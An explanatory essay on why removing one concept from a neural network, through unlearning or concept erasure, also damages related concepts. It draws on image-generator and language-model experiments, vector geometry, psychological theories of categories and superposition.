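# Why removing one concept from a neural network damages related concepts

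## What it means to remove one concept from a model

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. Concept removal is any attempt to make a network lose one concept, such as a kind of object, an artist's style, or a body of dangerous knowledge, while leaving it otherwise unchanged. Developers have tried this on language models and image generators, and the network usually gets worse at related concepts too, which researchers call collateral damage.

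Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, removed "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a program that turns a written description into a picture, and used an automatic classifier to identify what the new pictures showed. One of their removal methods, SalUn, retrains only the weights that matter most for the target concept. After SalUn was applied, the classifier found a horse in only 5 percent of the pictures requested as horses. For seven related animals, including donkey, pony and zebra, the rate at which it recognized the requested animal fell to an average of 39 percent of its level before the removal. For unrelated things such as cactus, jellyfish and melon, the rate stayed at 92 percent of its earlier level.

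The same happens with household objects. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), removing "cup" cut recognition of "wine glass" from over 90 percent to under 50 percent in every edited model. In *RippleBench* (2025), Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues asked whether a language model that loses its knowledge of anthrax also loses its knowledge of flu, vaccines and basic immunology. They tested eight methods for removing biological-weapons knowledge, and with all eight, accuracy dropped most on topics close to the target.

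### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the input's representation at that layer. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small language models with 16 layers, each of which produces 1,024 numbers for every word or word fragment. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 1,024 numbers fix a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, where distances and angles work as usual. Related inputs have points near each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Different cats all score high on features such as furriness and pointed ears, so their points form a cluster.

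A direction is a line through this space along which a concept varies. In representations of single words, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so adding one fixed list of numbers turns male words into female ones. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes two uses of a direction. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting an activation onto the line, which gives the activation's position along it. They can also change the concept by moving the activation along the line while the model runs.

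A feature is a single property that a network represents. In much of the literature, each feature has its own direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature correlate with a concept and that raising or lowering the feature change how the model handles that concept.

The idea that concepts have directions in a network is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it holds unevenly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word representations solved 75 percent of the king-and-queen puzzles on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one. Some concepts have other shapes. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. They also warn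 that a direction that controls, say, a model's refusal of requests may not be the only place where the network represents refusal. Deleting that direction may therefore leave the concept represented elsewhere.

### Where removal can act, and why developers want it

Removal can act on the activations while the model runs. The weights stay the same, and an extra step removes the target concept's direction from the activations before they reach the next layer. Removal from activations is usually called concept erasure, though the term also covers removal from image generators by any method. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) deals with erasure from activations. It mentions gender and toxicity as concepts one might want to erase, and information about a person's profession as something that may be lost along with gender.

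Other methods change the weights of a trained model. For language models, this is called unlearning. The simplest method trains the model further to raise its error on text about the target while keeping its error low on other text. A popular alternative, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for target text toward a random direction while keeping the activations for other text close to their original values. Some methods for image generators compute the new weights from a formula instead of training.

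Developers can also intervene during training. They can filter material on the target subject out of the training data, and most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Or they can train on everything and control which part of the network stores the knowledge. In selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues borrowed for their experiments, training on articles about the target subject adjusts only a small reserved part of the network, which developers can switch off afterwards. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes an image generator that learns unsafe material in a detachable branch from the start. The effect seems to last better when developers act early. In *DETER*'s (2026) experiments, which used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, active suppression during training made the subject much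 harder to teach back than either filtering alone or RMU did.

*ConceptGuard* (2026) gives practical reasons why filtering is not enough. Hazardous knowledge often enters a model through web-scale data or further training by third parties, where developers have little control over filtering. When a subject has both good and bad uses, filtering it out also removes the knowledge needed for the good ones. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model, and attackers can get around the refusal. Removal is meant to take away the ability, though current methods may only hide it.

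Typical hazardous subjects include biological weapons and writing software exploits. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) list privacy rules, users' deletion requests, copyright disputes and toxic output as further reasons for removal. Another is to reduce bias, for example by erasing the concept of gender. One method may not work for all of these purposes. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that networks represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, so removing them is two different problems.

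### Targets, neighbors and controls

The target is the concept to remove, a neighbor is a related concept that should survive, and a control is an unrelated concept used for comparison. Controls let researchers tell whether a method damaged the neighbors in particular or made the model worse at everything. The gap between 39 and 92 percent in the horse experiment suggests that the damage depends on relatedness.

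The boundary of the target concept is partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues took ten plausible relatives of "horse" and kept the seven whose activations lay close to it inside the network: pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule. But a mare is a horse, and a developer who wants to remove horses presumably wants to remove mares too. The 39 percent damage figure therefore includes some losses that are arguably intended, although the losses for donkeys and zebras are harder to describe as intended.

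Developers of language models use two datasets to specify what to remove. The forget set holds material whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds material whose knowledge should stay. Su and colleagues take both sets from the same subject, with fifty passages in each. Benchmarks more often fill the retain set from a general knowledge test with no stated relation to the forget set. Rinberg and colleagues object that this leaves out the knowledge between the two, where most of the collateral damage occurs. Wybitul and colleagues put such knowledge in a separate category. Their forget set was biology articles, their "adjacent" set was articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and their retain set was the rest of Wikipedia.

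### The arithmetic of deleting a direction

The simplest kind of removal already shows how a neighbor comes to harm. Let u be the target's direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1. To delete it from an activation x, take the projection of x on u, which is the dot product x · u, and subtract that much of u:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

The result has no component along u. Avitan and colleagues use this formula with an adjustable step size, which they cap so that no edit moves an activation too far from the values that natural inputs produce.

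Let x be a neighbor's direction, also of length 1. The dot product of x and the target's direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the cosine is 0.6. If we draw the target at (1, 0), we can draw x at (0.6, 0.8), with squared length 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Deleting the target's direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves x at (0, 0.8) with 0.64 of its squared length. If the cosine is 0.9, x starts at about (0.9, 0.44) and keeps only 0.19 of its squared length. In general, the fraction that remains is one minus the square of the cosine. A concept with a cosine of 0.1 therefore loses one percent of its squared length, and the loss rises steeply as concepts get closer.

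Measured angles cover much of this range. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for each of ten concepts over fifty prompts, at a layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion. Their distances correspond to a cosine of 0.67 between horse and donkey and 0.84 between horse and pony. Deleting the average horse direction would leave the donkey vector with 55% of its squared length and the pony vector with 29%. Castle has a cosine below 0.35 with every animal, and a vector with a cosine of 0.35 to the deleted direction would keep 88% of its squared length. These figures don't predict the effects of real removal methods, which are more complicated than subtracting an average. The cosines are probably also too high, because every concept was put into the same fifty sentence templates and some of the similarity between horse and donkey comes from the shared wording.

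Squared length also doesn't measure how well the network can use a concept. A neighbor reduced to (0, 0.8) is shorter than it was, but it still has a direction that later layers may read without trouble. It has lost the part it shared with the target, and the damage depends on how much the network relied on that part.

The same cosine can also arise in different ways. Suppose that "horse" is a mixture of two features at right angles, "hoofed animal" with 0.6 of the squared length and "horse only" with 0.4, and that "donkey" mixes the same "hoofed animal" feature with a "donkey only" feature in the same proportions. The cosine between "horse" and "donkey" is again 0.6, but this time a developer who can find the "horse only" feature can delete it without changing "donkey". "Horse" then keeps 0.6 of its squared length, but this figure doesn't determine whether the model has lost the concept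 of a horse or only an inessential part of it.

### Three explanations of the damage

One explanation is that the concepts themselves overlap. Horses and donkeys share many traits, so removing everything that makes up the concept of a horse also removes part of the concept of a donkey. A competing explanation is that concepts are separate, but the network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Their directions therefore cannot all be orthogonal, and deleting one also removes part of others. It is also possible that the network keeps its concepts separable enough, but the removal methods delete more than they need to.

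All three explanations can be partly true. Avitan and colleagues name both correlations in the data and superposition as sources of entanglement, the degree to which two concepts share structure inside a network. But the explanations differ on, among other things, whether separable parts exist. If concepts are separate units, a good enough search will find a feature that represents "horse" and nothing else, but if the concepts themselves overlap, the search will find only a fragment of the concept or something horses share with donkeys.

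It is also unclear whether shared structure causes the damage. Removing a concept damages related concepts that share structure with it, but an imprecise method might damage them for some other reason. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies varied the data or the method, but never the entanglement of the model itself. Researchers also disagree about whether some damage is unavoidable. Rinberg and colleagues think some of it is, because a model can rebuild removed knowledge from harmless fragments unless those are removed too. They consider other damage incidental, as when a method suppresses two unrelated topics because the same texts mention both.

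The disagreement has practical consequences for predicting the damage. If overlap drives the damage, developers should be able to predict it from the data or the activations before they change the model, which Su and colleagues set out to test. If the methods are at fault, a developer would have to know how each method goes wrong, or run it and check the result.

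## The case that concepts are graded and overlap

Removing one concept may damage related ones because the concepts themselves have no sharp boundary between them, as with horses and donkeys. This view conflicts with the classical theory of concepts, which holds that a concept consists of simpler ones that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), is that a bachelor is an unmarried man. If "horse" had a definition like that, a developer would know exactly what to remove and when the removal was complete.

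In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that many words can't be defined by a feature shared by everything they apply to. He invited readers to look for something common to board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses. He found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because relatives also resemble one another in overlapping ways, some in build and others in eye color. He also compared a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibers and not from one fiber that runs its whole length.

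In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) represent a family of items as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter stands for an attribute. Each item shares an attribute with at least one other, but no attribute is common to all four. Deleting B would damage AB and BC but leave CD and DE intact. To remove the whole family, a developer would have to delete all five attributes, which would also damage anything outside the family that has one of them.

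### What the members of a category share

Rosch and Mervis tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They chose 20 members each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two there was none. Even an attribute shared by all 20 could fail to define the category. For example, people eat every fruit on the list, but they also eat many other things.

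Rosch and Mervis then scored how much each item overlapped with the rest of its category. An attribute earned one point for each category member that had it, and an item's score was the total for all its attributes. Other students had already rated the items for typicality, meaning how well each one fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings closely matched, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist all members of a category must have a lot in common because they think of the best examples, which do.

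Neighboring concepts overlap most in their least typical members. In a later experiment with pictures, the more typical people rated a chair, the fewer attributes it tended to share with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67). The same was true of cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86). If overlap causes collateral damage, removing "truck" should harm truck-like cars more than ordinary ones.

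Correlations like these don't establish whether shared attributes make an item typical, so Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. In one set, students averaged 2.4 errors learning the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category and 9.5 on those that shared the fewest. They also judged the high-overlap strings to be better examples of the category. When the experimenters added a competing category that used some of the same letters, students averaged 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped with it least and 12.6 on those that overlapped with it most.

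This is good evidence that overlap shapes how people learn and judge categories, but weaker evidence about how they store them. The attributes were whatever students could put into words in ninety seconds, and Rosch and Mervis admit that such separate attributes may be "an analytic myth". They also offer family resemblance as a description of categories, not an account of how a mind processes them. Two concepts can both include "has wheels" whether a mind or a network stores that attribute once for both or separately for each.

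### Borderline members

Horse was on the vehicle list too, in 16th place of 20, between sled and blimp. That ranking measures how typical a horse is, but doesn't settle whether a horse is a vehicle at all. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether the first thing in each of 540 pairs of words belonged to the category named by the second, and later asked the same students again. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but on intermediate cases such as bookends they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

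Such disagreement could also arise if each person's concept had a sharp boundary but the boundaries were in different places. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) considers the case in which 60 percent of people call chess a sport. Each person might be 60 percent inclined to say so, or 60 percent of them might firmly believe it while the rest firmly believe the opposite. The repeated session suggests a mixture of the two, because people changed their minds most on borderline items but contradicted themselves less than they contradicted each other.

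*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998), an earlier paper by the same author, analyzed the published results for 482 of the items. Typicality ratings from a separate group of people predicted about 86 percent of the variation in how often students accepted an item as a member of a category. However, students accepted whales and porpoises as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. People evidently give some weight to what they know about a thing's nature as well as to how it appears to them.

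Parentage has only limited weight in how people classify animals. Hampton also describes an experiment about a creature with two zebra parents, which a special diet had caused to look and behave just like a horse. Only a third of participants said that it was really a zebra. For most of them, then, enough horse-like features could outweigh parentage.

### Similarity as a count of features

If concepts are bundles of features, similarity should depend on which features two bundles share. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, turned this into a formula, the contrast model. Let A be the set of a's features and B the set of b's. The similarity of a to b is

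S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts the features. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task.

Similarity can be asymmetric in this model because α and β need not be equal. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus mainly on a, so features that only a has lower the similarity more than features that only b has. Suppose a zebra has 8 features, a horse has 10, and they share 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of zebra to horse is 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3, and the similarity of horse to zebra is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2. When α is greater than β, an item with fewer features is more similar to an item with more features than the reverse.

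Tversky found the pattern in several kinds of data. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. In another experiment, 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed block letters were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. People mistook the two for the same letter 17.1 percent of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 percent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

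The evidence from direct ratings is weaker. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 students how similar various countries and animals were and found no asymmetry, even for five of Tversky's own country pairs. They eventually found one by having the same people rate both directions, and concluded that these asymmetries appear only under narrow conditions. Regardless of how people rate similarity, damage can be asymmetric as long as the concepts differ in size, because losing the same number of features removes a larger share of the smaller concept.

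### Prototypes, exemplars and regions

Other theories treat similarity as distance. In prototype theory, the mind keeps a summary of a category's typical member and judges new things by their similarity to it. Hampton adds a threshold. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership rises from 0 to 1 over a borderline region and then stays at 1. This explains why robins and penguins are both fully birds, even though robins are the better example.

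Exemplar theory does without the summary. In the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's version, the generalized context model, a category is the collection of its remembered examples, and similarity falls exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = e^(−c d(x, y))

The distance d can give some dimensions more weight than others, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The probability that someone calls x a horse is its total similarity to all remembered horses divided by its total similarity to all remembered examples of every category being considered. If c = 1 and the only remembered examples are a horse at distance 1 and a donkey at distance 2, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so the probability of "horse" is 0.37 / 0.51, or about 73 percent.

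If we now delete the remembered horse, the remembered donkey is untouched, and the new animal is classified as a donkey with probability 1. Donkeys are still classified correctly, but horses are now classified as donkeys too. So a theory can treat all category membership as a matter of degree and still predict that deleting one concept won't harm its neighbor, as long as each concept has its own store of examples.

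In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or weight. He proposes that natural concepts are convex, which means that if two points lie in a region, so does every point on the straight line between them. For example, any shade between two shades of red is also red.

If each concept has one prototype in the space and every point is assigned to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are always convex, provided distance is measured in a straight line. The border between two regions is where points are equally far from both prototypes. For example, if the horse prototype is at 0 on a single dimension and the donkey prototype is at 10, the border is at 5. An animal at 4.9 is then a horse and an animal at 5.1 is a donkey, although both are poor examples and they hardly differ. Graded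 typicality therefore doesn't prove that the border between two concepts is blurred.

In the spatial picture, a concept can be removed in two ways. Deleting the horse prototype reassigns its region to neighboring concepts, much as in the exemplar model. Deleting a dimension does far more damage. If ear length distinguishes horses from donkeys, a method that removes the ear-length dimension to hide horses also removes the model's means of recognizing donkeys.

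### Which claim makes the damage spread

People who write about fuzzy concepts tend to conflate graded typicality, graded membership and shared features. Only shared features explain how removing one concept can damage another.

Concepts can have graded typicality and still be completely separate. Whether a woman is a grandmother depends only on whether she is the mother of a parent, but white hair, a rocking chair and home-made cookies make her, in Hampton's example, a more typical one. This ranks members within a single concept, so it doesn't show what would happen to other concepts if that one were removed.

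When membership in a concept is a matter of degree, it is unclear exactly what should be removed. If bookends are partly furniture, nobody can say whether losing them along with furniture is collateral damage or what the developer wanted. The mares in the horse experiment raised a similar problem. Graded membership therefore makes damage hard to count, but it gives no reason to expect damage to things that are clearly not part of the concept, as a donkey is clearly not a horse.

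Even if every concept had an exact definition, as the classical theory holds, removing one would damage others that share its features. A bachelor is an unmarried man, and a spinster is an unmarried woman. Deleting both parts of "bachelor" would remove "unmarried" from "spinster" and "man" from "husband". Fuzzy concepts add a different difficulty. Without a definition, the developer has no list of features to check and so can't know when the removal is complete.

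The argument from shared features also depends on the premises that the network stores a shared feature once and uses it for several concepts, and that removing a concept removes its shared features along with its distinctive ones. If the network kept a separate copy of "hooves" for each animal, as the exemplar model in effect does, a developer could delete the horse's copy and leave the donkey's. Theorists who hold that most concepts are atoms, with no features as parts, would reject the argument regardless of these premises.

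### Deleting a horse on paper

The table uses a small invented example to show what follows if both premises hold. It sorts the features of four concepts into groups and counts how many features each concept has in each group.

| Features | Horse | Donkey | Zebra | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an animal, has four legs, has hooves, has a mane, eats grass | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carries people or loads, lives on farms | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
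| Has a chess piece in its shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighs, has long hair all the way down its tail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a tuft at the end of its tail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has stripes, lives mostly in the wild | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Has stone walls, has towers, has a gate, keeps out attackers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| **Lost when all of horse's features go** | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
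| **Share lost** | 100% | 78% | 63% | 20% |

The share a neighbor loses is the number of features it has in common with the target, divided by its own total. Tversky discusses this quantity, f(A ∩ B) / f(A), as a special case of a model related to the contrast model, where A is the neighbor's set of features and B is the target's. A different list of features would give different percentages, and someone could reduce the castle's loss by leaving out the chess piece. The order of the neighbors is harder to change, because on any sensible list horses have more in common with donkeys than with castles.

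Deleting one direction, as in the arithmetic of the previous section, does less damage than deleting every feature of the concept. If each feature has its own axis, at right angles to the rest, and each concept is a list of ones and zeros, the cosine between two concepts is the number of features they share divided by the square root of the product of their feature totals. For horse and donkey it is 7 / √90, or 0.74. Deleting the horse direction removes 54 percent of the donkey's squared length, 31 percent of the zebra's and only 2 percent of the castle's.

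The gentler method also removes less. Activations can still vary along the separate axes for hooves, manes and neighing, so a later layer could use those features to identify the animal as a horse. Preventing this requires deleting the features themselves, which causes the greater damage shown in the table.

### What the view predicts

If shared features cause the damage, concepts less similar to the target should be damaged less. The horse experiment fits this, though an imprecise method might produce the same pattern. The typicality results lead to a more specific prediction. The most typical members of a category share far more attributes with each other than the least typical members do, so removing a typical vehicle such as "car" should harm other vehicles more than removing an atypical one such as "elevator".

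"Similarity" also needs a definition before anyone can test this. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden, and 60 percent chose Hungary. The substitution changed which features seemed to matter. A similarity score people give in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to which features concepts share in a network, and a failed prediction could mean that the score was wrong, not the theory.

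Damage may also be asymmetric. In the table, deleting all of horse's features removes 5 of zebra's 8, or 63 percent, while deleting all of zebra's removes 5 of horse's 10, or 50 percent. Concepts with few features of their own should lose the largest share when a neighbor with many features is removed. If each concept is instead a single direction, the damage is symmetric, because the cosine between the two is the same in either order, and deleting one direction removes 31 percent of the other's squared length. Removing each of two concepts from a fresh copy of the same model and comparing the losses would help to distinguish these accounts. Unequal losses would be evidence against the single-direction account, although the removal method might also have changed the model more for one concept than for the other.

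Finally, there should be no natural point at which to stop deleting. Suppose a developer deletes the horse's features in order, starting with those whose loss affects its neighbors least. Deleting neighing and the long-haired tail takes nothing from the neighbors, but the horse keeps 8 of its 10 features, and no other concept in the table has all 8. Deleting the chess piece, the carrying and the farm as well leaves the horse with 5 features, and takes 2 from the donkey and 1 from the castle. The remaining 5 describe a generic hoofed animal, and whether the model still has the concept of a horse depends on what the developer wanted to prevent. Deleting those 5 removes the horse completely, but leaves the donkey with 2 of its 9 features.

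The prediction is weaker for concepts that are further apart. Rosch and Mervis themselves hold that the attributes of real things come in bundles with natural breaks between them, and that everyday categories such as "chair" and "car" follow those breaks. A removal aimed at horses therefore has plenty of room to stop before it affects castles. There may be a break even between horses and donkeys, since each has features the other lacks. The view is strongest for a target like "furniture" or "dangerous biology", whose members share few features that things outside the category lack.

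## The case that concepts are separate units stored in shared space

A rival explanation is that concepts are distinct, but a network has to store more of them than it has room for. The classical theory of concepts seems to support the idea that they are distinct, since it gives every concept an exact boundary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces the theory to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what all pious things share and rejects a list of pious acts as an answer. On a strict version of the theory, a correct definition determines whether the concept applies to each possible thing. A square, for example, is a closed, flat figure with four equal sides that meet at right angles.

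But a concept can have an exact border without being separate from other concepts. "Bachelor" and "spinster" both have exact borders, yet both definitions include "unmarried". Almost all psychologists now also reject the classical theory, which holds that concepts have exact definitions.

Atomism makes the stronger claim that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Concepts* (1998). On this view, a thought is about horses because it has a lawful connection to actual horses. Knowing that horses have manes may be useful, but it isn't part of the concept. Deleting "horse" would therefore take nothing away from "donkey".

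One of Fodor's main arguments is the "pet fish" problem. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet or a typical fish. People understand "pet fish" by combining the concepts "pet" and "fish". If those concepts were prototypes, meaning summaries of typical members, combining the two summaries should produce the typical pet fish, but it doesn't seem to. Fodor concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. Prototype theorists reply that people combine the two summaries and then correct the result with what they know about pet fish, such as that they live in bowls.

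Even if Fodor is right, removing one concept could still damage related ones. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, distinguish two senses in which a concept can have structure. It may contain other concepts, as "dropped the accordion" contains "accordion", so that nobody can think the whole without thinking the part. Or it may only be linked to them by inference. Someone can think "red" without thinking "color", provided they are disposed to infer that red things are colored.

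If "horse" contains "animal", removing every part of "horse" also removes "animal". If the two are only linked, a developer could cut the link or delete "horse" and leave "animal" intact. Laurence and Margolis favor a mixed theory in which concepts are atoms with links to several kinds of structure. That theory allows clean removal, but a method that deletes everything linked to "horse" would still damage "donkey".

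### Some odd numbers are better than others

The best-known experiment against graded concepts used categories that have exact definitions. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), the psychologists Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman asked people to rate how good examples were of categories such as "odd number" and "female", and of everyday ones such as "fruit". People rated 3 a better odd number than 447, and they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category. They gave graded ratings even when they had said that a number is either odd or not.

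Typicality ratings therefore can't show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong and her colleagues considered a theory in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate set of rough cues for recognizing examples quickly. The ratings might reflect only the cues.

The linguist George Lakoff replied in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) that the study refutes only people who treat typicality as degree of membership. He thought typicality had many sources. One source for numbers is that people use the single digits to build all the others, which makes 3 a natural reference point. Graded theorists can also cite evidence that doesn't rest on typicality. The students disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about whether bookends are furniture, but they would be very unlikely to do so about whether 447 is odd.

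The study is less relevant to collateral damage than its fame suggests, because it tested typicality rather than how a mind or a network stores shared features.

### How a network can store more features than it has dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have their own version of the separate-units view, in which the units are features. Its classic statement is by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which they split into two claims. An activation breaks down into features that can be understood independently, and each feature has a direction. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the activation is

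x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Suppose an input contains a horse at strength 2 and snow at strength 1, represented by the directions W_horse and W_snow, each of length 1. A later layer can measure the horse's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with W_horse. The result is 2 + (W_horse · W_snow). The second term is interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

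A space with 100 dimensions can hold only 100 directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only need to be close to 90 degrees, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if it can still work with some interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces this arrangement. Their toy networks compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then try to restore the list:

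x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If we leave out the ReLU, training in effect minimizes the sum of two penalties:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first penalty is for features the network fails to represent, and the second is for features that overlap. Without the ReLU, storing an extra feature never reduces the total penalty. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no penalty when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero.

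The number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity, meaning how often each one is absent. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

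The pentagon arrangement works better when features are sparse, because they then rarely occur together. Neighboring corners have a cosine of 0.31, and corners further apart have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings for the other features should be 0, but they are 0.31 for features 2 and 5 and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant removes the other two. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. Two or more features coincide on only 8 percent of inputs when each is present 10 percent of the time, but on 81 percent when each is present half the time.

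Whether stored features are usable also depends on how they are read. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a network can store two sparse features in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each. Similarly, deleting the whole dimension destroys both features, whereas deleting only its positive values spares the feature stored as negative values.

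### Random packing predicts the wrong damage

Collateral damage is hard to explain by superposition alone because the predicted effect is so small. Many mid-sized language models have activations with 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Deleting one direction removes the square of that cosine, about 0.02 percent, from the other's squared length.

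Storing many features doesn't change this much. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to the target has a cosine of about 0.08 with it and loses less than 1 percent when the target is deleted. Deleting 100 random directions removes about 2.4 percent from everything else. The horse and donkey vectors measured in Stable Diffusion had a cosine of 0.67, which means a loss of 45 percent. A method would have to delete more than 1,800 random directions to do that much damage, and the castle vector would then lose as much as the donkey vector.

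If features were packed at random, removing one concept would cause only tiny damage to others, regardless of their meaning. But the observed damage is large and concentrated on related concepts, so superposition can explain it only if related features are stored close together.

### Where the toy networks put related features

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on groups of features that tend to occur together, and on features that never do. Their examples of features that occur together were fur, ears and eyes for animals, and corners, windows and doors for buildings. When the network had enough dimensions, training put features from the same group at right angles to one another. In one experiment, two groups of ten features had to share ten dimensions. Each group spread out over all ten with almost no overlap among its own features, so nearly all the overlap was between the groups.

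If the groups were animals and buildings, deleting "fur" would damage the building features and leave "ears" and "eyes" almost untouched. This is the opposite of the pattern that would explain the damage to donkeys. Because the building features are at right angles to each other and span the whole space, the fractions they lose add up to 1, the equivalent of one entire feature.

Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions when they had to share space. Removing the line that one lies on therefore removes the other completely. But "horse" and "castle" are as mutually exclusive as "horse" and "donkey" when labeling a single object, so this arrangement doesn't specifically pair related concepts either.

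When space was tighter, features that occurred together did end up side by side. Three such pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair at neighboring corners. Even in this arrangement, deleting one feature's direction damages its partner no more than it damages unrelated features. The partner and three unrelated features each lose 25 percent of their squared length, and the feature at the opposite corner, also unrelated, loses all of it.

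Only one arrangement in these experiments concentrates the damage on related concepts. If two features occur together often enough and space is short, the network stores their sum and discards their difference, so removing one also removes the other. But the network then no longer stores them as separate units, so this is the same explanation that superposition was supposed to replace.

### Correlations in real text bring relatives together

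Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would generalize to real networks, and later work has revised their account. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy network but replaced the made-up features with words. They cut Wikipedia text into about 1.8 million blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. For each block, they recorded which of 10,000 common words it contained. The network had to compress this list into a few hundred numbers and then reconstruct the list from them.

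The network restores a word's value from its own signal plus interference from every other word present. Interference between words that occur together helped it do this. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so it is useful for "December" to raise the value for "Christmas". Training arranged the twelve months in a circle, with "Christmas" near the months it occurs with. A text that lists all twelve months doesn't make the network wrongly detect "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

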